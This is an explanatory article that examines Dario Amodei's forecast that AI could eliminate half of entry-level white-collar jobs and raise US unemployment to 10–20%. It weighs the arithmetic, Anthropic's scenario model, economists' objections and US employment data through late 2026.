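# Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs

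## What Amodei predicted and what the numbers would require

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 28 May 2025 the news site Axios published an interview in which he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Entry-level white-collar jobs are, roughly, first or junior posts in office or professional work. Amodei named technology, finance, law and consulting as examples, but he did not formally define the term or say how many such jobs there are, which is much of the reason the forecast is hard to judge.

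### The interview and its wording

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports two forecasts in a single sentence, one about entry-level white-collar jobs and the other about unemployment across the whole labour market. Neither implies the other. If half the junior posts in law and finance disappeared but the people who would have filled them found work elsewhere, unemployment would hardly change. A bad recession could also push unemployment above 10% without AI playing any part.

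Amodei said only that each outcome "could" happen, and he gave neither a probability. Counted from the interview, the window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so by December 2026 about six months of it have passed.

Most of the memorable language came from the reporters. "Wipe out" is from their paraphrase of Amodei. "Bloodbath" appears in the headline and twice in their own text, but never in a quotation from him. The line about "tens of millions of jobs" is also their wording. A year later, a Fortune headline still described him as "warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath".

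The reporters also described the order in which he and others feared the losses would come. Firms would first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling the posts that people leave, and only then replace staff with AI agents (programs that carry out work on their own). Because the early steps involve no layoffs, displacement here means the loss of either an existing job or one that an employer would otherwise have offered, because AI does the work. This order was based on an expected change in how firms use AI. Anthropic's data at the time showed mostly augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task. Amodei expected a shift to automation, where AI does the task instead of the person, within "a couple of years or less". He also suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue to spread the gains.

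### How the forecast changed in the retelling

The next day he told CNN that unemployment would jump sooner than politicians and businesses expected, according to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*. After he appeared on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, CBS News summarised his view as the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and a spike in unemployment within five years. His own words on the programme were milder. He said it was "hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact" unless somebody intervened. Quartz, which printed that quotation, dropped the "could" from his warning and wrote that he argues AI "will erase" half the jobs. Amodei has sometimes dropped it himself. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quotes him telling Fox News that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems".

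Amodei restated his prediction most carefully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026. He recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but later in the essay he described the same jobs as "being disrupted". A disrupted job may survive with different duties, so a forecast of disruption is much easier to fulfil than one of elimination. He also corrected readers who had missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably was not.

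The essay's discussion of labour does not repeat the unemployment forecast. It does include a range of 10–20%, but for annual economic growth. Amodei was still concerned, though, and expected a short-term shock of unprecedented size, citing chiefly the speed and breadth of AI progress.

By May 2026 Amodei was giving more room to a hopeful possibility. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him on stage with Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, invoking the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more of something once it becomes cheaper to produce that the work involved grows. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people do the remaining 10% and get through ten times as much of it. Lichtenberg read this as a new narrative. It looks more like a change of emphasis than a retraction, because Amodei had already used the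 same arithmetic about farm machinery in the January essay, before betting "pretty strongly" against AI following that path. In May he also said that AI's speed could still bring "this big disruption".

### What 10% and 20% would take

*The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release of the official unemployment rate, defines unemployment narrowly. People count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find some in the past four weeks. People awaiting recall from a layoff count even if they haven't searched. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed.

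In October 2026 the labour force was 170.7 million, and 7.1 million people, or 4.1%, were unemployed. In a labour force of that size, a 10% rate would mean 17.1 million unemployed, 10 million more than in October, and a 20% rate would mean 34.1 million, 27 million more. Even 10% would be unusual. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that the annual rate peaked slightly below 10% after the global financial crisis.

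How much of this could the jobs forecast supply? The sum is short:

added unemployment = (jobs lost × share of losers still looking for work) ÷ labour force

Amodei didn't say how many entry-level white-collar jobs there are, so this estimate assumes 15 million. Eliminating half would cut 7.5 million jobs. If all those workers were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by 4.4 points, to 8.5%. If a third of them had found other work, it would rise by 2.9 points.

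A second calculation starts from the 62.4% of American workers whom Korinek and colleagues class as "cognitive", meaning that they work in management, professional, sales or office occupations. That is about 102 million people on October's employment figures. The group is wider than the one Amodei had in mind, since it includes teachers, nurses and shop assistants, and the share of it that is entry-level is a guess. The table shows results for several guesses, on the assumption that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work.

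| Entry-level share of cognitive jobs | Entry-level jobs | Half of them | Points added | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 million | 5.1 million | 3.0 | 7.1% |
| About 15% | 15 million | 7.5 million | 4.4 | 8.5% |
| 20% | 20.4 million | 10.2 million | 6.0 | 10.1% |
| 30% | 30.6 million | 15.3 million | 9.0 | 13.1% |

The predicted job losses could produce 10% unemployment by themselves only if about one in five cognitive jobs is entry-level and nobody who loses one finds other work. For unemployment to reach 20% this way, more than half of all cognitive jobs would have to be entry-level, which is too large a share for the term to be meaningful.

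If there are 15 million entry-level jobs, losing half of them would leave unemployment 2.5 million people short of a 10% rate and nearly 20 million short of a 20% rate. Some of the additional losses could be among more senior workers, and the Axios paraphrase ("especially entry-level gigs") suggests that Amodei expected this. Others could follow from lower spending, as people who lose their pay cut back and restaurants, shops and builders lay off workers whose jobs AI cannot do. For unemployment to reach 20%, each entry-level job lost would have to be accompanied by the loss of about 2.6 other jobs.

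The unemployment rate can also miss job losses entirely, and young people are the most likely to be missed. A graduate who applies for junior posts and gets none counts as unemployed, one of the "new entrants" who numbered 778,000 in October. But a graduate who never starts looking, and stays on at university or at home, is outside the labour force and isn't counted as unemployed. A graduate who takes a few hours of bar work counts as employed, because any paid work in the survey week is enough. If all 7.5 million people in the example gave up looking, the rate would rise only from 4.1% to 4.3%, with 7.5 million fewer people at work. Official figures already show 6.0 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job in October, and counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to 7.4%.

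Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. The labour force had shrunk by about 178,000. AI may not have played a part, but an AI shock that discouraged people from looking for work would make the rate look better in the same way.

The least certain number in the calculation is the share of displaced workers still looking for a job, because it depends on how fast they find other work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 22% of unemployed Americans found a job each month in the 2010s. If 7.5 million jobs disappeared evenly over four years and displaced workers found jobs at that rate, only about 700,000 of them would be searching at any one time, adding 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If all the losses came within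 one year, the rate would still be only about 1.6 points higher at the end of it. Double-digit unemployment would therefore require far larger losses, a collapse in the chance of finding another job, or some of both.

### Anthropic's scenario model

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory modeled this process in a September 2026 working paper of the Anthropic Institute. The paper comes from Amodei's own company, although they state that the views are theirs. Their model follows the US economy to the start of 2030, a few months before Amodei's window ends.

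The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and instances of those tasks, such as one contract review. AI capability is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, all of which are in cognitive occupations. Korinek and colleagues put it at 14% in mid-2026, based on how people use Claude at work. Adoption is the share of instances of those tasks on which people use AI, and they set it at 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1.4%, the share of the economy's work that involves AI at the model's starting point.

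Displacement comes next. Some AI use automates a task and some augments the worker, and new technology also creates new tasks for people. The net share of tasks that passes from people to machines is, to a first approximation:

capability × adoption × automated share of AI use × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

Augmentation also frees a little labour. A worker with AI spends less time on each contract, and in the model the extra demand for cheaper contract reviews uses only half of the time saved.

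In the model, employers of cognitive workers now need fewer people. They first stop replacing workers who quit, and lay off staff only when that is not enough, which is close to the order in the Axios article. A large enough pay cut would keep everyone in work, but cognitive pay adjusts slowly, closing half the gap in a year, so layoffs follow.

The last step is the job search. Demand for workers grows in all other occupations, such as construction, transport and cleaning, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The model therefore assumes that searching outside a worker's old group is only 17% as effective as searching inside it, both in normal times and in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, reasoning that switching groups gets harder when many people try it at once. The rise in unemployment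 equals the number of workers cognitive employers have let go minus the number other employers have hired.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (share of tasks AI can affect) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net share of tasks passing to machines | 1% | 7% | 27% |
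| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios differ so much because their inputs are multiplied together. Capability is only two and a half times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net transfer of tasks is 27 times as large.

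Only the extreme scenario comes near Amodei's figures, and its result is close to the bottom of his range. A 21.5% fall in cognitive employment is about 22 million jobs at October's level, roughly one and a half times the assumed stock of 15 million entry-level posts. About 14 million of the displaced workers would become unemployed, and the rest would move to other occupations. In this model, 10% unemployment therefore means that many mid-career white-collar workers lose their jobs too. In the Axios interview, Amodei imagined an economy growing at 10% a year in which "20% of people don't have jobs". The extreme scenario has faster growth, at 15.4% a year, and lower unemployment.

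Unemployment depends nearly as much on how pay adjusts as on AI. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with cognitive pay that barely adjusts, unemployment reached 15.2%, the highest figure they report but still well short of 20%. With fully flexible pay, unemployment fell to 3.1%, but cognitive wages ended 42% below their path without AI. Workers could therefore be much worse off even if the unemployment forecast proved completely wrong.

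Some of the model's omissions could make its unemployment estimates too low, and others could make them too high. It has no recessions or spending effects, so it cannot capture layoffs in one sector causing layoffs in another, which a 20% unemployment rate would probably require. It also has no advances in robotics, which could close off the manual jobs that displaced workers move into. Both omissions make the extreme result look too low. But the model also leaves out any policy response, and nobody in it gives up looking for work, so measured unemployment could be lower than it shows. It does not separate workers by age or seniority, so it cannot be used to test the forecast about entry-level jobs.

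Economists who read a draft disagreed about the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Korinek and colleagues "attach no probabilities" to the three scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median outcome from those answers was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6%.

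Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how fast capability and adoption are rising. The unemployment rate will be a slower indicator, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Under each scenario, we would expect a rate near 4% in late 2026.

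## Amodei's reasons and the objections to them

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and most people who want a job still have one. Amodei accepts this history and illustrates it with farming in his January 2026 essay. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive and raised their pay. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, which made the farmer's remaining work more valuable because each hour of it produced more food. Farm employment collapsed only when tractors and combine harvesters did nearly all the work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and a low single-digit percentage do now. The others moved into factories and later into offices.

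Some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that every task a machine takes leaves less for people. He agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed, but worries that AI will also be able to do the new work that replaces the old. That worry isn't a fallacy, but the history of farming offers no evidence for it, so he gives four reasons to expect a different outcome from farming's: AI's speed, its breadth, its progress from lower to higher ability, and how quickly its weaknesses are fixed.

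### Speed and slow diffusion

Amodei's evidence that AI is advancing quickly comes mostly from programming. He writes that in about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. People can't change occupation that fast. He says this speed makes the transition more painful but does not by itself stop employment from recovering.

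One objection is that firms change much more slowly than AI models. Kathryn Anne Edwards, the labour economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, grants that AI arrived "with a splash" but expects firms to take a while to adjust. Amodei replies that he has already allowed for this. He suspects that AI will be capable of most or all jobs in much less than five years, and he gave a range of one to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs because adoption takes longer. He also argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted any earlier technology, and that start-ups will either help slow firms to use it or take their customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected the same loss of jobs within about 18 months.

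Amodei's reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on two uncertain dates, and a delay in either could push the job losses past May 2030.

Edwards also points out that the United States has recovered from a faster shock. In March 2020 half of all leisure and hospitality workers lost their jobs within three weeks, and the labour market took three years to recover. But restaurants needed waiters again when they reopened, whereas a bank that uses AI for its junior analysts' work would have little reason to rehire them when business improved. An economy can also adjust too late to help the people who were working when the change began. David Autor and Neil Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving after 1815, and that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising during industrialisation.

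### Breadth and the search for other work

Junior jobs in law, finance and consulting require different knowledge but similar general abilities. Amodei argues that if a new technology disrupted only one of these fields, recruits could move to the other two and students could change their degrees. But AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new office jobs appear, which is why he calls it a "general labor substitute".

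A serious counterargument is that the economy has created many new kinds of work in the past. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They warn against a "lump of expertise" fallacy, the belief that only so much new expertise is left to master. US statistical agencies, for example, did not recognise data scientists as an occupation until 2018. But new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value, and Autor and Thompson accept that it may not appear fast enough to offset the losses.

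Autor and Thompson also point out that AI differs from earlier software. Programmers once had to spell out every rule, so computers could not do work that people understand only through practice. Modern AI learns from examples and can pick up some of this tacit knowledge, which makes Amodei's claim about new jobs more plausible. But Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will have jobs in 2030, and that these jobs will not be fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Their forecast for 2030 doesn't rule out 10% unemployment, the bottom of Amodei's range, because most adults would still be working. It conflicts with the idea that AI will replace most kinds of human labour by 2030.

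Displaced office workers might also turn to physical work. Amodei doubts that this would protect them for long, because machines already do much of it and powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, but he notes that AI is already common in customer service and that some people find it more patient than a therapist. These examples show that customers sometimes accept a machine, but employment in this kind of work depends on how many would pay extra for a person, which the examples don't establish.

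Edwards argues that too few of the country's 170 million workers hold jobs exposed to AI for the losses to be catastrophic. If a firm needed 20 people instead of 200, she says, most of the other 180 would find work, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. She calls "borderline absurd" the prediction of a permanent "idle class", a phrase Platformer attributes to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

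Her argument is strong against the idea that workers would stay unemployed permanently, but Amodei's unemployment figures do not require that. It is weaker against a shock across many occupations. She has in mind a recession in the technology industry, whose workers could look for jobs elsewhere, while Amodei is concerned with much of the cognitive workforce, about 102 million people by the definition in Anthropic's scenario model. If AI cut hiring in all those occupations at once, the average length of unemployment in normal times would be a poor guide to how long people would be out of work.

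### Progress from lower to higher ability

Amodei has watched Anthropic's models go from mediocre to very strong at programming, and he sees the same progression beginning in other white-collar work. He fears that AI will therefore displace people according to their general intellectual ability, which retraining can't easily change. Those at the lower end could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

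Autor and Thompson think automation's effect on wages and employment depends on which parts of a job it replaces. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and the remaining work needed more expertise. Their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could then do the job, so employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%.

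Autor and Thompson apply this reasoning to software. Routine coding is a chore for senior engineers but the main skill junior engineers can offer employers. They predict that AI will lower entry-level pay and may increase employment, as people who know what they want to build enter the field without deep technical training. That would be bad for many graduates, but very different from losing half their jobs.

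The prediction holds only while some of the work still needs a person. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat either alone, until computers improved so much that the human no longer helped. Amodei expects the same to happen in office work, because he thinks AI is improving "fairly uniformly" across skills.

Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, shares part of the worry. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35 staff did. Many of them were young, and he worries about people who learn a profession by doing such work. He calls the risks uncertain but objects to "unrealistic denials" of them. He also distinguishes what AI could replace from what it should replace. His evidence is his own judgement about one unusual office.

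If firms stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experts. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and other forms of supervised practice to replace that training. But somebody has to pay for these programs, and if trainees pay tuition, the programs are not a substitute for entry-level jobs.

### Quick repair and uneven capability

Gaps in what machines can do have often protected workers' jobs. In Amodei's example, a machine makes widgets but someone must still load the raw material. If loading takes 1% of the effort previously needed to make a widget, the same workers can produce 100 times as many. He thinks AI will leave fewer lasting gaps, because developers measure where a model fails, collect examples of the task and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for a permanent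 limit, but developers soon fixed it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gives radiology as a counterexample, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI has since spread through almost every part of radiology, yet radiologists are still in short supply. Reading images was only one of their tasks, and Hinton has admitted that he gave it too much weight. Amodei similarly says in a footnote that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

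Recent figures from an AI company's own staff give some support to each side. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

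| Research tasks delegated to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A doubling in seven months is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's argument. But researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still needed a person's help, and the researchers complained about the agents' judgement.

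Those failures protect jobs, but not necessarily all of them, because a team may need fewer engineers if one can fix the tasks that several agents fail. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The Rundown AI does not suggest that OpenAI plans such a cut, and AI researchers are not typical office workers. Still, the answer suggests that an agent can replace some staff long before it can do a whole job.

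### When cheaper services create more work

In May 2026, Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, which is the main reason to hope that partial automation will not reduce employment. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, saw that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI will likewise increase demand for labour. Cheaper legal services, for example, could mean more work for lawyers.

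Lichtenberg reports that Amodei paired his example of a job that is 90% automated with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. Here the slowest part is the person, whose time becomes more valuable as everything around it speeds up. Whether the jobs survive depends on how much more customers buy:

jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = growth in output × share of the work that people still do

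With a tenth of the work left, output must grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. If it only triples, 70% of the jobs go.

Demand for many services is unlikely to grow tenfold. A company won't buy ten times as many audits because each one is cheaper, for example. Prices will also probably fall by less than the labour required, since the firm still has to pay for the AI and its offices. If the price drops by 70% and customers spend the same total as before, they will buy about 3.3 times as much. With each unit needing a tenth of the labour, only a third of the jobs will remain.

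The argument also fails if AI takes over the last 10% of the work. If people's share shrinks to 1%, output has to grow a hundredfold to keep the same amount of work for people, and if it shrinks to zero, no increase in demand helps. Amodei's argument about quick repair matters most here, because he doubts that the human share will stay the same.

Jevons's argument could also hold for a profession as a whole but not for its entry-level workers. Lichtenberg points out that cheaper legal services could benefit a law firm's partners while its first-year associates lose the document review that used to be their job. Total employment among lawyers might even rise while entry-level hiring fell.

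Business leaders who reject Amodei's warning tend to expect growing demand to preserve jobs. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that mass job losses would come only if the world ran out of ideas. *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts this view with Amodei's. In June 2026 Huang went further, telling Bloomberg that talk of AI reducing jobs was "complete nonsense" and that the number of software engineers was increasing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Growth in that occupation would be good evidence that demand for software can expand, but only limited evidence about audits or insurance claims.

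Jamie Dimon, who was on stage with Amodei in May, said that capitalism is "very good at recreating jobs", though not always in a town that loses its factory. Amodei agreed that economies are flexible. He added that companies can do the same work with fewer people or do more with the people they have, and that the second option takes creativity.

Even where the jobs remain, workers may not share the gains. Edlich and Slok (2026) found in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wages grew more slowly in the occupations that use AI most, but they found no detectable effect on employment.

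### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, economists can use the law of comparative advantage to explain why people might still have work. Under this law, two parties gain from trade if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even when one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 advisory calls, while a person can write one report or make one call. In the time it takes to make a call, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. The person should therefore make calls. If the person makes a call instead of writing a report, the AI can make one fewer call and write ten more reports. The number of calls stays the same and there are nine extra reports.

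The law of comparative advantage guarantees that there is a use for a person's time, but not that it will earn a decent wage. If customers don't care whether a person or an AI handles a call, they won't pay the person more than the AI would charge, which is the cost of a hundredth of a machine hour.

| Cost of one machine hour | Most a person can earn per call, and so per hour |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 |
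| $1,500 | $15 |
| $100 | $1 |

The person is equally skilled in every row, and only the price of the machine hour changes. That price depends on how scarce computing power is. When computing power is scarce, customers bid up its price and leave the less valuable tasks to people. If data centres become plentiful, the price falls, and so does the person's wage. Some customers may prefer to talk to a human, which would raise pay above these limits.

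Amodei also argues that when AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, tiny transaction costs can wipe out the gains from trade. If arranging and checking each call a person makes costs $2, nobody will hire that person at any wage when AI makes the same call for $1.

Current AI is a long way from this example. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That comes to about $53 per agent hour, which is very rough because it divides a median by an average. An agent that costs that much and fails more than half of its longer tasks still leaves plenty of room for well-paid people. If an agent at the same price could make 100 good calls an hour, a person could earn no more than about 53 cents per call.

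### The charge of marketing

Some critics think Amodei's warnings are a sales pitch. A company that says its product can replace half of all junior staff is also telling employers how much they could save. Huang has come close to making this charge. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, and claimed that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it (Nusca, 2025). Anthropic replied that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. In September 2026 Huang alleged "ulterior reasons", but he was talking about AI doomsday warnings rather than jobs (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

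In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei answered the charge that his warnings are "doom marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him saying that he discusses possible remedies in every interview, and that three-second clips on social media make his warnings look like a stunt. He said his concern was still "of the same order". He also repeated his forecast of 10–20% unemployment to ABC News.

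People are also suspicious of his optimism. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei may have softened his message in May because the earlier warning was hurting Anthropic politically. If both the warning and the softer message are seen as public relations, we can't use that suspicion to decide which is right.

Amodei's commercial motive is a good reason to give less weight to claims that only he can check, such as his sense of progress from inside Anthropic. Outsiders can measure whether law firms are hiring fewer associates or whether demand for audits has grown tenfold, so his motive has no bearing on those questions. Huang has a commercial motive too, since Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on and a public backlash could hurt its sales, but that doesn't weaken his example of the radiologists.

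## What US employment data show so far

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that 6.9 million people were unemployed, 0.9 million fewer than in November 2025. The rate is far below Amodei's range, but that isn't strong evidence against his warning yet, because even the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model has unemployment near 4% at this point.

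The job market is weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. Employers added an average of only 47,000 jobs a month over the last three months, according to Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, in *A weakening labor market* (2026). The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), thinks that is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. Firms can therefore cut hiring substantially before the national unemployment rate rises.

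### Young people and office workers

The forecast is about people starting their careers, who have higher unemployment. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except the one for recent graduates, which is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculation reported in FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

| Group | Unemployment rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
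| Whole labour force | 4.0% | November 2026 |
| People aged 20–24 | 7.5% | October 2026 |
| Graduates aged 22–27 | 5.2% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Graduates aged 25 and over | 2.6% | October 2026 |
| Management and professional occupations | 2.1% | October 2026 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.7% | October 2026 |

The unemployment rate for people aged 20–24 was 7.1% in August, 8.0% in September and 7.5% in October, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of a trend. The trend is clearer for recent graduates, whose unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to its lowest level in more than a year. If AI were pushing large numbers of graduates into unemployment, we would expect their rate to have risen during 2026.

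But some graduates may have found work by taking jobs that don't typically require a degree. The New York Fed classifies these workers as underemployed, and they made up 42.5% of recent graduates with jobs in the third quarter. The share was also 42.5% at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020.

The low unemployment rates for office occupations also leave out people looking for their first job, because the bureau classifies unemployed people by their last job. Before seasonal adjustment, 6.72 million people were unemployed in October, but the occupational groups add up to 5.94 million. The gap of about 780,000 is close to the number of new entrants, 769,000. Unemployment among professionals could therefore stay at 2.1% even if law firms stopped hiring graduates.

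Payrolls show which industries are growing. Over the past year, the fields Amodei named have gone in different directions:

| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (includes publishing, film and telecoms) | 2.85 million | 2.73 million | −4.2% |
| Computer systems design | 2.38 million | 2.35 million | −1.1% |
| Insurance | 3.01 million | 2.92 million | −3.0% |
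| Securities and investments | 1.15 million | 1.18 million | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1.23 million | 1.25 million | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1.86 million | 1.91 million | +2.5% |
| All nonfarm jobs | 158.4 million | 159.3 million | +0.6% |

Law and consulting grew at least three times as fast as employment overall, which is hard to reconcile with AI already eliminating much of their work. Insurance is the most worrying case on the list. By November, it had lost jobs for 13 months in a row. But none of these figures separates junior from senior staff, so a law firm that hired three partners and dropped two associates would count as growing.

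In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, which is how Amodei expected displacement to begin. The comparison's weakness is its assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace. The shortfall could reflect anything that has changed since the pandemic, and the report offers AI only as a possible cause.

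### The payroll evidence on young workers

The best-known evidence of an AI effect comes from the payroll company ADP's records on millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to track employment by age and occupation up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement, but employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study put the gap among young workers at 16%, and it has widened steadily since August 2025.

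A 19% gap does not mean that 19% of the jobs have disappeared. It compares two groups:

gap = 1 − (growth factor of exposed jobs ÷ growth factor of less exposed jobs)

If employment of young people in less exposed jobs rose by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that their employment in exposed jobs fell by 11% (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). If employment in less exposed jobs rose by 23%, the same gap would mean almost no fall in exposed ones. Young people who leave programming to become electricians widen the gap because they reduce employment in exposed jobs and increase it in less exposed ones.

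Other data give the finding some support. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Its result is compatible in size with the payroll one, although the definitions and timing differ. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the payroll researchers work, cites a similar finding on junior employment by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

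That report also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Chandar, one of the three payroll researchers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used the household survey in 2025. These results are consistent with the payroll study, which also finds no general decline, but they limit how much anyone can infer from it about the labour market as a whole.

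The results also depend on how exposure is measured. Theoretical exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do, while observed exposure is how much of it people actually use AI for. The household-survey study also separates two kinds of use in conversations with Claude. In automating use, people hand over a task or send back errors for Claude to fix. In complementary use, they refine a draft, check their own work or learn something. This distinction is more directly relevant to Amodei's prediction, since an occupation can use AI heavily without losing any jobs. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found average employment gains in the more exposed sectors but declines where AI substitutes more directly for workers.

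Exposure scores don't show whether a particular firm cut a particular job because of AI. The payroll records don't show what happened to people who weren't hired, and ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, examines how observed exposure to AI relates to unemployment and the hiring of young workers. In July 2026, McCrory, the company's head of economics, published an essay summarizing 18 months of its research. He reported that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. But he found that hiring of young people in highly exposed roles had weakened over the previous year.

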